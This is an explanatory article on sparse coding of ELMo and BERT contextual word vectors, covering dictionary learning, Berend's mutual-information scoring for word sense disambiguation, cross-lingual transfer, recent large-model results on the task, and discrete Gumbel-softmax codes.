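# Sparse coding of BERT-era contextual word representations

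## Word vectors in context and sparse codes

Language models, which are programs that learn to predict words in text, represent each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name. Sparse coding rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a larger set learned beforehand. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something recognisable, such as a topic, a grammatical form or one meaning of an ambiguous word. Between 2019 and 2021, a few groups tried this on ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018 whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it.

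The learned set of directions is called a dictionary, and each direction in it is a dictionary vector. A vector's sparse code is the list of weights, called coefficients, that rebuilds it from the dictionary vectors. Nearly all of the coefficients are zero.

### One vector for every use of a word

The older kind of word vector is static. Tools such as word2vec and GloVe record which words occur near each other in a large body of text and give each word in the vocabulary one vector, usually of 300 numbers. The vector for *bank* is therefore the same in a sentence about a river and in a sentence about a mortgage, and it blends the two meanings because the training text contains both. The vector for *left* likewise combines a verb (she left), a direction and a political wing. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) points out that a static vector for *get* has to cover some thirty meanings.

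The blend is usually uneven. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) lists the ten words whose GloVe vectors lie closest to that of *play*, including *playing*, *game*, *players*, *football* and *multiplayer*. The list mixes verbs and nouns, most of them about sport and none about the theatre.

One fix is to learn a separate vector for each sense of a word. But then, as Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) object in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, another program has to identify the word's sense before it can pick the right vector. Contextual models avoid this problem by computing a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the word and its surroundings, without a fixed list of senses.

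### One vector for every occurrence

Peters and colleagues' model, ELMo, does this with two recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and carry a running state. One runs left to right and learns to predict the next word, and the other runs right to left and learns to predict the previous one. ELMo computes a starting vector for each word from its spelling alone, then passes it through two layers of these networks, joining the two directions' outputs end to end at each layer. Each occurrence of a word therefore has three vectors, and only the upper two depend on the sentence.

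With these vectors, the nearest neighbours of *play* depend on the sentence it appears in. For a baseball sentence about a "spectacular play", the nearest match in a test collection was a sentence praising a player's hitting and all-round play; for a sentence about a Broadway play, it was one about actors. Peters and colleagues also found that the first of the two upper layers was better at identifying parts of speech (97.3% against 96.8%), while the second was better at identifying word senses (an F1 score of 69.0 against 67.4). These small gaps gave an early reason to expect that different layers encode different information.

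Unlike ELMo, BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the Transformer architecture, and it has many more layers. BERT-base has 12 layers with vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 layers with vectors of 1,024. ELMo's two networks each use the context on only one side of a word, and their outputs are then joined, whereas every layer of BERT uses both sides at once.

BERT splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) had already used word pieces, because a translation program with a fixed list of words will always encounter names and numbers that are not on the list. Song, Salcianu and colleagues describe the splitting rule in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020). It is greedy, taking the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what remains. If a vocabulary held *dis*,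 *disk* and *less* but not *diskless*, the rule would produce *disk* and *less*. So what the literature calls BERT's "word vector" is sometimes the vector of a fragment. Wiedemann and colleagues average the fragments back into one vector per word. The sparse-coding study discussed in most of the later sections keeps them separate, so its printed examples sometimes highlight only part of a word.

BERT is trained to recover a random 15% of the word pieces in each passage. The training procedure replaces 80% of these pieces with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random piece, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture to reduce the mismatch between training and later use, when the text contains no mask symbols. BERT is also trained to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source document. Neither task uses labels for word meaning, so if BERT's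 vectors for *bank* differ between passages about rivers and mortgages, they do so because the difference helps in guessing missing words.

BERT's vectors for a word do seem to differ by sense. Wiedemann and colleagues plotted its vectors for *bank* from a collection in which people had marked each occurrence with one of six senses. Some senses formed clearly separate clusters, while in the same plot for ELMo the main senses were only slightly separated. Such plots reduce many dimensions to two and can distort distances, so they are weak evidence alone, but the group also got better results identifying senses with BERT's vectors than with ELMo's.

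### What each layer adds

BERT's input vector for a word piece is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position in the passage, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence. This vector contains no information about the neighbouring words. Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. First, attention passes information between words by computing, for each position, a weight for every position in the passage and taking the weighted sum of vectors derived from them. Then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately.

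Each of the two steps adds its output to the vector it receives. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and put a skip connection around each step, so a step that receives $x$ and computes $f(x)$ passes on $x + f(x)$. The vector at layer 8 therefore still contains, in some form, what the layers below contributed.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds its approach on the idea that a layer's output is the sum of all the modifications made so far. If so, they argue, one dictionary should work for all the layers, and the same dictionary vector should be traceable from the layer where it first appears to the layers above. BERT's output is not exactly a sum, because each step outputs $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + f(x))$, where layer normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers in the vector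 after every addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls this arrangement Post-LN and names BERT as an example. BERT-base has two steps in each of 12 layers, so a contribution from the bottom passes through 24 rescalings on its way to the top, and the amount of rescaling depends on the vector. The running-sum picture is therefore a good motivation for a shared dictionary, but it does not guarantee that one will work.

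### Sparse coding

Write $x$ for a vector that needs explaining, with 768 numbers in the case of BERT-base. Write $\Phi$ for the dictionary, a table whose columns are the dictionary vectors, and $\alpha$ for the code, one coefficient per column. Sparse coding assumes that $x \approx \Phi\alpha$ with few non-zero coefficients, and finds the code by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \Phi\alpha \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i \qquad \text{with every } \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

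The first term is the squared error, which is the squared distance between the real vector and its reconstruction. Alone, it would favour using as many dictionary vectors as it takes to get $x$ exactly right. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ for every unit of coefficient. (In general it sums absolute values, but a plain sum is the same thing when no coefficient can be negative.) Because this rate is constant, a dictionary vector that would reduce the error by less than $\lambda$ per unit gets a coefficient of exactly zero, which makes the code sparse. A penalty on squared coefficients would let many tiny coefficients survive, because its rate falls towards zero as a coefficient shrinks.

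The procedure learns the dictionary by minimising the same quantity over many vectors, alternating between finding the codes and adjusting $\Phi$. It must also limit the length of the dictionary vectors, for a reason Hoyer explains in *Non-negative sparse coding*. Without the limit, one could make every dictionary vector ten times longer and every coefficient ten times smaller, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but reduce the penalty to a tenth. Repeating this rescaling would make the penalty negligible.

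A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more vectors than each vector has dimensions. A dictionary with as many vectors as dimensions, none of them redundant, can rebuild any given $x$ in only one way, but an overcomplete dictionary can do so in infinitely many. The penalty determines which one is used.

The smallest case that shows this has two dimensions and three dictionary vectors: the horizontal $(1, 0)$, the vertical $(0, 1)$, and the diagonal of length one, which is about $(0.71, 0.71)$. Let $x = (1, 1)$, and let $\lambda = 0.27$, the value that Yun and colleagues settled on for BERT. One can rebuild $x$ from the two axes or from the diagonal. Here is what each costs, first with a perfect reconstruction and then with the best coefficients for that choice of vectors:

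| Code | Rebuilt vector | Half the squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axes, 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| Axes, 0.73 and 0.73 | (0.73, 0.73) | 0.073 | 0.394 | 0.467 |
| Diagonal, 1.41 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Diagonal, 1.14 | (0.81, 0.81) | 0.036 | 0.309 | 0.345 |

The L1 penalty favors the diagonal because exact reconstruction takes coefficients totaling 2 with the horizontal and vertical vectors, but only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with the diagonal. The best coefficient for the diagonal is $1.41 - 0.27 \approx 1.14$, because increasing it further would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. This leaves a residual of $(0.19, 0.19)$, so adding a little of the horizontal or vertical vector would reduce the error at a rate of 0.19 per unit but increase the penalty by 0.27 per unit. Both of their coefficients therefore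 stay at zero.

For $x = (2, 1)$, the best code uses two vectors, with weights 1.26 on the diagonal and 0.84 on the horizontal, and again zero on the vertical.

Two features of the toy case carry over to real dictionaries. First, the reconstruction always comes out a bit short, $(0.81, 0.81)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, because the penalty shrinks each active coefficient. Second, the numbers don't determine whether $(1, 1)$ is one thing or two things at once, which makes the result harder to interpret. Hoyer showed the same ambiguity in an experiment with 3-by-3-pixel pictures composed of single bars and double bars, which are two single bars side by side. A method with the non-negativity rule but no sparsity penalty, given room for six features, found the six single bars, which were enough for a perfect reconstruction. Sparse coding with ten features also recovered the four double bars, because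 giving a double bar its own entry shortens the code. The double bars were among the ingredients of those pictures, but in a language model nobody knows the ingredients, so a dictionary vector could be an elementary property or a combination that turns up often.

The remaining condition, that no coefficient may be negative, is meant to make the codes easier to read. If dictionary vectors can cancel one another, a code can describe something by what has to be subtracted from it, which Hoyer thought contrary to the ordinary idea of parts making up a whole. *Word Equations* (2020), which expresses static vectors through ordinary words and grammatical labels, allows negative coefficients. It gives *carbon* as 0.79 of *nitrogen*, minus 0.38 of capitalisation, plus 0.3 of *fossil* and so on. Subtracting capitalisation is easy to understand, but the code for *reefs* includes small negative amounts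 of *demon* and *witches*, which are hard to interpret. The drawback of the condition is that a non-negative code needs two dictionary vectors for two opposite directions, where a signed code could use one. Hoyer's original definition also required the data and the dictionary to be non-negative. Yun and colleagues keep the requirement only for the coefficients, so a dictionary vector can point in any direction.

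### Codes for static vectors

Several groups had already applied sparse coding to static word vectors. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) turned 300-number GloVe vectors into codes of 3,000 coefficients, 91% of them zero. That leaves around 270 active coefficients per word, nearly as many as the original 300 numbers. The average score across four kinds of word vector and seven language tasks still rose from 71.0 to 75.2 with the sparse codes. The codes were also easier to interpret. In one test, judges saw five words, four of which ranked highest on one dimension of the vector, and had to pick the odd one out (for example, *identity* among *naval*, *industrial*, *technological* and *marine*). Three judges averaged 57% on the original dimensions and 71% on the sparse ones; guessing would average 20%.

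In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) use a simplified model of how text arises to explain why a word's static vector should be a sum of sense vectors. In the model, the static vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it, taken over all the places where the word occurs. Suppose *tie* means a garment in some places and a drawn match in the others. The average then splits into two parts, each weighted by how common the sense is, and so does the static vector. If the senses occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, the static vector approaches $\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vectors the senses would have had as separate words.

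They tested this with artificially ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the corpus, trained a vector for the invented word, and compared it with the predicted vector. The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was about 0.9 with ten pairs and stayed above 0.7 even when about 90% of the vocabulary was in such pairs.

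To recover the senses of real words, Arora and colleagues learned about 2,000 dictionary vectors and allowed each word at most five, using a hard cap instead of an L1 penalty. For *spring*, one vector was near *dampers* and *brakes*, one near *flower*, one near *creek*, and two were related to seasons and weather. For *tie*, one vector was related to clothing, two to kinds of sporting result, and one to electrical wiring, while the fifth was mistakenly near *soprano* and *operatic*. They say that the last one or two of the five are often wrong. They did not restrict the signs of the coefficients, but most were non-negative.

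The direct predecessor of the BERT work is *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with the 2021 paper. They learned 1,000 dictionary vectors from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, using the non-negative objective above with $\lambda = 0.5$, and named each one by reading the words with the largest coefficients on it. The top words for one were *hospital*, *medical* and *physician*, and for another they were a long list of superlatives. The vector for lower-case *china* had a country component, a specifically Chinese component and a crockery component. *King* had a "bedding" component in vectors trained on general web text, presumably because of king-size mattresses, but not in vectors trained only on Wikipedia. They could not interpret somewhat under 10% of the dictionary vectors, including some whose top words seemed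 to have only their rarity in common.

Their best-known example is *apple*, which Yun and colleagues quote when introducing their own method. The largest named component of its vector is mobile devices and IT, with a weight of 0.22, followed by fruit (0.16), living organisms (0.11) and dessert (0.09). A catch-all component labelled "other" has a weight of 0.42.

The result is striking because the procedure was given no explicit information about the company, but it is less complete than it looks. The four readable components cover a bit more than half of the word, and the largest share, 42%, is "other", which groups everything too minor to name in the figure. These numbers must be shares of the total rather than raw coefficients, because the five add up to exactly 1, while GloVe vectors in this study have an average length of about 7.2 and the dictionary vectors have length 1.

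The code for *apple* is the same in a recipe and in a phone review, so it lists the word's senses without indicating which one is in use. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limit of their work and suggest trying contextual vectors next, adding that preliminary results on Transformers looked good.

Sparse coding's success on static word vectors did not guarantee that it would work on contextual ones. The derivation by Arora and colleagues depends on averaging. A static vector is a mixture of senses because it pools every occurrence of the word. A contextual vector represents a single occurrence, in which a word such as *apple* normally has one sense, so there may be no mixture of senses to separate. A sparse code would then have to separate something else, perhaps the word's identity, its grammatical role and the topic of the sentence. There are also far more vectors to encode, since BERT-base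 produces 12 for every word piece in every text, while GloVe has one per vocabulary entry. The contextual studies examined whether the same decomposition works when the vector already depends on the sentence.

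## Sparse BERT codes matched to WordNet senses

Word sense disambiguation is the task of picking, from a fixed list of a word's senses, the one the writer meant. If the sparse code of a contextual vector preserves what the vector encodes about a word's meaning, a program should be able to do this from the code alone. Sobroza, Kim-Dufor and colleagues (2019) built compressed codes for this task in *Sparse associative memory based on contextual code learning for disambiguating word senses*, and Berend (2020) applied ordinary sparse coding to BERT in *Sparsity Makes Sense*. Berend's sparse codes led to the right sense more often than the original vectors did, but sparsity was only part of the reason, because the method also scored the senses differently.

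### Senses, training text and test words

English systems usually take their list of senses from WordNet, a database that groups words into sets with a shared meaning, called synsets. *Dog* is in one synset with *domestic dog* and in another with *chase*. WordNet 3.0 has 117,659 synsets for 147,306 words and phrases, and *bank* alone belongs to 18. The distinctions are often finer than an ordinary reader would make. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *week*, which has one sense for seven days starting on a Sunday and another for any seven days in a row.

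Most systems learn from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which people labelled 226,036 of the 802,443 tokens (words and punctuation marks) with WordNet senses. These labels cover only about 16% of WordNet's senses, according to *Language Modelling Makes Sense* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2019).

Researchers pool five older test sets into one with 7,253 labelled words. The usual measure is the F-score, which equals the percentage of right answers when a system answers every case. A program that ignores the sentence and always gives a word's most frequent sense scores 65.2. (Loureiro and Jorge report 64.8, probably because one figure counts frequencies in SemCor and the other takes the sense that WordNet lists first.) A well-known system from 2010, which learned from features such as the neighbouring words and their parts of speech, scored 68.4, so a gain of two points is respectable on this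 test.

### Averaging the dense vectors

Berend's baseline follows Loureiro and Jorge, whose method is simple. They run the SemCor sentences through BERT, collect the vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$ of all the words labelled with a sense $s$, and average them:

$$v_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

To disambiguate a new word, the program computes its vector and chooses the sense with the most similar average, considering only the senses that WordNet lists for that word and part of speech. With a fallback to the most frequent sense for words that SemCor never labels, this method scores 73.5, compared with 67.9 for the same procedure with ELMo's vectors.

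Loureiro and Jorge then removed the need for the fallback by giving each sense without labelled examples the average vector of its synset. If the synset had no examples either, they used the average of the synsets under the same more general term (*dog*, in the case of *pug*), and if those had none, the average of the whole broad category, such as animals. These steps raised the share of WordNet's senses with a vector from 16% to 27%, 75% and finally 100%, and the score from 68.9 to 70.0, 73.0 and 73.8. Adding BERT's vectors for WordNet's definitions raised the score to 75.4, and also adding a static vector for each word left it unchanged.

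The averages can give sensible matches even without a list of candidates. Loureiro and Jorge compared *played* in several sentences with all of the roughly 200,000 senses in WordNet. In a sentence about Marlon Brando and Corleone, the nearest sense was acting a role. With Serena Williams and Wimbledon it was taking part in a game, and with David Bowie in Tokyo it was performing at a place. But over the whole test, removing the candidate list lowers the score from 73.8 to 42.7. Adding static vectors, which help to identify the word itself, raises it to 66.0. The ordinary test is thus much easier than finding a word's meaning from its vector alone, since the program is given the word and has at most 59 senses to choose from.

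### Scoring senses with a sparse code

Berend also starts from BERT-large, which gives each word 25 vectors, one from the input stage and one from each layer. Berend averages the vectors of a split word's fragments, treats each layer separately and scales every vector to length 1. Sparse coding with non-negative coefficients then learns 1,500, 2,000 or 3,000 dictionary vectors from all of SemCor, including unlabeled tokens. The sparsity penalty is 0.05 throughout, which is not comparable with Yun and colleagues' 0.27 because a penalty's effect depends on vector length. On average, a word has roughly 15 to 50 non-zero coefficients, depending on the layer and dictionary size.

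Berend first uses the sense labels at this step, to build a table with one row for each dictionary vector and one column for each synset. For every labelled word in SemCor, Berend adds the word's coefficients to the column of its synset. The cell in row $b$ and column $s$ holds the sum of the coefficients on dictionary vector $b$ for all words labelled with sense $s$. Because the labels belong to synsets, an example of *automobile* also provides evidence about *car*.

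Dividing every cell by the grand total gives shares that add up to 1, which one can treat as probabilities. Write $p_{bs}$ for the share of one cell, $p_b$ for the share of its whole row and $p_s$ for the share of its whole column. If the dictionary vector and the sense had nothing to do with each other, $p_{bs}$ would be about $p_b \times p_s$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is called pointwise mutual information. It is positive when the vector and the sense occur together more than chance would predict, and negative when they do so less. Berend replaces negative values with zero and divides the rest by $-\log p_{bs}$:

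$$\varphi_{bs} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \log \dfrac{p_{bs}}{p_b\, p_s}\right)}{-\log p_{bs}}$$

The highest possible score is 1, for a dictionary vector and a sense that only ever occur together.

Berend computes a new word's code with the same dictionary. To score a candidate sense, the method multiplies each coefficient in the code by the association score between its dictionary vector and that sense, then adds the products. It chooses the sense with the largest sum.

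Here is a made-up example with two dictionary vectors, A and B, and two senses of *bank*:

| | River edge | Financial firm |
|---|---|---|
| A, summed coefficients | 30 | 10 |
| B, summed coefficients | 10 | 50 |
| A, association score | 0.52 | 0 |
| B, association score | 0 | 0.47 |

The sums add up to 100. A's cell for the river edge has a share of 0.30, and its row and column each have a share of 0.40. The logarithm of $0.30 / 0.16$ is 0.63, and dividing by $-\log 0.30 \approx 1.20$ gives a score of 0.52. A's cell for the firm has a share of 0.10, less than the $0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.24$ expected by chance, so its score is zero. B's cell for the firm has a score of $\log(0.50/0.36) \approx 0.33$ divided by 0.69, which is 0.47. Suppose *bank* appears in a new sentence with a coefficient of 0.2 on A and 0.6 on B. The river edge scores $0.2 \times 0.52 \approx 0.10$ and the firm scores $0.6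 \times 0.47 \approx 0.28$, so the program picks the firm.

Dividing by $-\log p_{bs}$ keeps rare senses from scoring too high. Suppose SemCor also had a single example of a bank of switches, with a coefficient of 1 on A. Without the division, the switches sense would have a mutual information of 0.90 with A, against 0.61 for the river edge, because a sense with very little total weight gets a high score with whatever it occurs with. A later *bank* with weight only on A would then be assigned the switches sense because of one example. With the division, the river edge scores 0.51 and the switches 0.20.

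SemCor's labels cover about 33,000 senses and the largest dictionary has 3,000 vectors, so most senses cannot have their own vector and must correspond to a combination of vectors shared with other senses. That is enough for this test, since one vector active in texts about money and another active in texts about landscape would separate the two common senses of "bank".

### How the scores compare

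For the main comparison, Berend used 3,000 dictionary vectors and the average of BERT's last four layers. With SemCor as the only training text, the method scored 75.7, against 73.8 for Loureiro and Jorge's averages. The size of the dictionary made no significant difference. Berend then added more evidence to the table without relearning the dictionary. Adding WordNet's definitions raised the score to 76.8, and using a version of the definitions in which many of the words have sense labels raised it to 78.8.

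Berend also compares the sparse codes with GlossBERT, a 2019 system that scored 77.0. GlossBERT retrains BERT to read a sentence together with a candidate definition and predict whether the definition fits the word. Berend writes in the abstract that sparse codes surpass the results of more complex task-specific models like this one. The score of 78.8 does, but it relies on labelled definitions, which contain 614,435 labelled words, nearly three times as many as SemCor. GlossBERT had only SemCor and the plain definitions. With the same material, the sparse codes score 76.8, which is 0.2 points lower, or about 15 of the 7,253 test words. They practically tie with GlossBERT without any retraining of BERT.

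A stronger system is missing from the table. Bevilacqua and Navigli (2020), in *Breaking Through the 80% Glass Ceiling*, describe EWISER, which trains a small network on unchanged BERT-large vectors and lets the score of each synset draw on the scores of related synsets in WordNet. If SemCor has no example of *default* in the sense of a preset option, for instance, that sense can still benefit from a high score for *option*. EWISER was the first system to pass 80 on the pooled test, a figure that people often quoted as a limit because it is an estimate of how often human annotators agree. Berend cites EWISER and says that, unlike the sparse codes, it relies on the structure of WordNet. But so does Loureiro and Jorge's method, which is in the table. Berend also leaves out a 2019 ensemble of eight models by Vial and colleagues, whose scores Bevilacqua and Navigli list. With those systems put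 back, the scores are:

| System | SemCor only | Plus definitions | Plus labelled definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged BERT vectors | 73.8 | 75.4 | – |
| Sparse codes | 75.7 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| GlossBERT | – | 77.0 | – |
| Ensemble of eight models | 76.7 | – | 79.0 |
| EWISER | 77.0 | 78.3 | 80.1 |

The systems in each column are only roughly comparable. The averaged vectors use WordNet's hierarchy even in the first column, the EWISER version that scores 77.0 has some indirect access to definitions through ready-made synset vectors, and in the last column both EWISER and the ensemble also use WordNet's example sentences. Still, the sparse codes consistently beat plain averaging by 1.4 to 1.9 points and trail EWISER by 1.3 to 1.5.

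### How much of the gain comes from sparsity

Berend replaced dense vectors with sparse codes and averages with association scores. He tested each change separately in ablation experiments, and neither worked well alone. Averaging the sparse codes of each sense, without mutual information, did much worse than any version that used mutual information. Applying the association scores to BERT's dense vectors severely reduced performance.

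Both failures have plausible explanations. Some dictionary vectors are probably active for a very large share of words. Averaging keeps them among the largest entries for every sense, although they do little to identify the right one, whereas their mutual information with every sense is close to zero. The dense vectors can contain negative numbers, so sums over many words partly cancel and do not behave like shares of a total. Each of their 1,024 numbers is also non-zero for nearly every word, which leaves no pattern of presence and absence for the scores to reflect.

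Dividing by $-\log p_{bs}$ when scoring improved the score by at least four points at every layer, and dropping the negative values improved it further. The gain from the division is larger than the sparse codes' advantage over the dense averages.

The sparse codes seem to make a better way of scoring senses possible, but it is less clear whether they have to be sparse. Berend kept the sparsity penalty at 0.05 throughout, so the experiments do not show whether a sparser or denser code would do better. A useful control would have been to split each of BERT's 1,024 numbers into a positive and a negative part and score the resulting 2,048 non-negative features in the same way. About half of these features would be active for any given word. If they did as well as the dictionary, the improvement would be due to non-negativity and the scoring formula.

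The dense averages are also a fairly weak baseline, since they compress all the examples of a sense into one point. But Berend's 75.7 also beats the 74.2 of Bevilacqua and Navigli's baseline, a small network trained on SemCor with the same kind of BERT-large vectors, so the advantage is not only due to a weak comparison.

### Parts of speech and the best layers

To see whether the method works beyond word senses, Berend replaced the synset labels with 17 parts of speech and ran it on four English treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical labels. The dictionary was still the one from SemCor. For each method and treebank, Berend chose the best layer on separate development data. The figures are percentages of words with the right tag:

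| Treebank | Averaged BERT vectors | Sparse codes | Best layer, averaged | Best layer, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWT | 86.7 | 91.8 | 13 | 13 |
| GUM | 89.6 | 92.9 | 13 | 13 |
| LinES | 91.2 | 94.6 | 13 | 14 |
| ParTUT | 90.7 | 93.0 | 6 | 11 |

The gains of 2.3 to 5.2 points are larger than those for word senses, but neither column is a strong result for this task. Peters and colleagues had reached 97.3% with ELMo, though on different text. The experiment does show that a dictionary learned without labels contains usable information about grammar as well as meaning, and that the same scoring method can extract both.

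The best layers differ between the two tasks. Parts of speech come out best from the middle of BERT-large's 24 layers, and word senses from near the top. Berend (2023), in *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD*, gives English word-sense scores for each of the last four layers:

| Layer | Averaged BERT vectors | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 74.4 | 77.5 |
| 22 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
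| 23 | 74.5 | 77.9 |
| 24 | 73.6 | 76.2 |

Sparse codes are ahead by about three points at each layer, and both methods do slightly worse at the last one. The order matches what Peters and colleagues saw in ELMo's two contextual layers. These results suggest where sense information is easiest to extract with these particular methods, but a layer that does worse may still contain it in a form that needs a more flexible classifier.

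### Using the English table for other languages

Sense-labelled text is scarce outside English, so Berend tried to reuse the English dictionary and association scores for 17 other languages. For each language, Berend took a BERT-style model trained on that language or on a few related ones, and learned a linear map, in one version a pure rotation, from its vectors to those of English BERT. The map was trained to bring together the vectors of word pairs from translated sentences, such as *Glas* and *glass* in "Es steht ein Glas auf dem Tisch" and "There is a glass on the table". Most languages had 20,000 training pairs, but Slovenian had only 1,285. To disambiguate a German word, the program maps its vector into the English space, computes a sparse code with the English dictionary and compares the senses using the English association scores.

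The average score over the 17 languages rose from 62.0 to 68.5. The lower figure belongs to dense averages from XLM-R, a single multilingual model that serves all the languages, and the higher one to sparse codes from the separate models. Berend attributes 5 points of the gain to the separate models and 1.5 to sparsity. But the experiments cover all four combinations, and the split depends on the order in which one makes the changes:

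| | Averaged dense vectors | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|
| One multilingual model, no map | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Separate models, mapped to English | 67.0 | 68.5 |

Introducing the sparse codes first adds 4.1 points, and the separate models then add another 2.4. The two changes evidently correct some of the same errors, so neither has a fixed share of the gain. The starting point is also rather low. Pasini and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had already reached 65.7 with the large version of XLM-R, so the improvement over the best earlier result is 2.8 points.

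The advantage of the sparse codes is consistent, however. With separate models they beat the dense averages in 16 of the 17 languages, and in Danish they lose by less than a tenth of a point. Berend decided for each language whether to divide the mutual information by $-\log p_{bs}$, but using either setting for all languages hardly changed the overall average, whereas in the English ablations the same division had raised the score by at least four points. The later study used different training material and target models, and it is unclear which difference matters.

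### Where the task stands in 2026

Large language models now do this task far better than any of the systems from 2020. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 of them by giving each model the word in its sentence, some of the surrounding text and a numbered list of WordNet's senses, and asking for the number of the correct sense. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 95.6%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 94.9%, but the differences among these three are not significant. In a study from as recently as 2025, which Philippov and colleagues summarise, GPT-4o scored 82.5 on a sample of 400 words on which a human expert scored 91.25.

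The 95.6% is for a corrected version of the test with 4,861 words. It omits one of the five original test sets and all words with a single listed sense, which any system gets right. The same answers from GPT-5.5 score 85.4% against the original labels. The difference comes from two revisions of the labels. In the second, three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 disputed words and changed 211 labels. This procedure somewhat favours language models, because the lexicographers saw only words on which several versions of GPT-5.5 had disagreed with the label, so any correction was likely to agree with a model. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found that models from other companies, including Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained nearly as much from the new corrections. The corrections are therefore probably mostly right.

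SemCor has errors too. When Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 words, its labels differed from 21% of the human ones, and from 30% for verbs. They then retrained three systems from 2020 and 2021 on the new labels, changing nothing else, and scores on the original, human-labelled test rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points. This gain is larger than the gap between Berend's method and either the dense averages or EWISER, all of which used the old labels. Small differences between systems of that period may therefore partly reflect how wrong labels affected each one, and Berend's table of sums would have included the same errors.

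Part of the remaining error comes from the list of senses. The three lexicographers all chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the 363 disputed words. After Philippov and colleagues merged senses that differ only slightly, full agreement rose to 63.1%, and the best models scored almost 99% on the whole test.

Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, reach a similar view from a different test. On 20 ambiguous words with broadly defined senses, the best of the open models tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, chose the correct sense 97% of the time. When models had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the best score was 89% without a list of senses and 96% with one. Many of the errors came from distinguishing meanings too finely, as when a model treated a social club and a club's decision-making body as two meanings of *club*.

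Comparing a word's vector with precomputed sense vectors is still useful where cost matters. Philippov and colleagues built a small system that does this, Glite LENS, which uses one network for the sentence and another for the definitions. It scores 83.6 on the original 7,253 words, against Berend's 78.8, and costs about 13 cents per million words to run, while GPT-5.5 at its highest setting costs about $10,700. Glite LENS uses dense vectors, and training them for this comparison takes the place of Berend's sparse codes and association scores.

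## Discrete codes for word senses in ELMo

In Berend's codes, each active dictionary vector has its own coefficient, and the number of active vectors varies from word to word. In 2019, Sobroza and colleagues used a more rigid code for the same task, made of groups of on/off units with exactly one unit on in each group. They worked with ELMo's vectors and mainly wanted to save memory. Biology also motivated their design, since neurons are noisy and the brain can probably rely more on which neuron in a group is most active than on how active it is.

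### Turning a vector into a row of choices

The method uses the upper of ELMo's two contextual layers, which gives 1,024 numbers per word, 512 from each reading direction. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted middle stage, converts these numbers into a code. The middle stage has $M$ groups of $K$ units, and the code lists which unit is on in each group. With four groups of four units, the code (2, 1, 3, 1) means that the second unit is on in the first group, the first unit in the second group, and so on.

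Shu and Nakayama (2017) introduced this architecture in *Compressing Word Embeddings via Deep Compositional Code Learning* to shrink tables of static vectors. They hoped similar words would get similar codes, such as (3, 2, 4, 1) for *dog* and (3, 2, 4, 2) for *dogs*. In a film-review classifier, their codes cut the GloVe table from 78 MB to 1.23 MB, and accuracy went from 87.2% to 87.4%. Because a static table has a fixed number of rows, they could compute every code once and discard the encoder. ELMo computes a new vector for each new context, so Sobroza and colleagues keep the encoder and discard the decoder, which rebuilds the vector. They trained the network on the One Billion Word dataset, the same text used to train ELMo.

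Training such a middle stage is awkward. A network learns by small adjustments to its weights, each in the direction that reduces the error, but the choice of the highest-scoring unit does not respond to small adjustments. The winner stays the same for a while and then changes all at once. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, solve this by making the choice soft during training. If the encoder gives unit $i$ of a group the probability $\pi_i$, the unit's activation is

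$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. The activations in a group always add up to 1.

Without the noise, three units with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have activations equal to those probabilities at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the activations are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 0.1 the first unit's activation is 0.999. A low temperature therefore approximates a hard choice while still letting small changes have small effects, but it makes the training signal more erratic.

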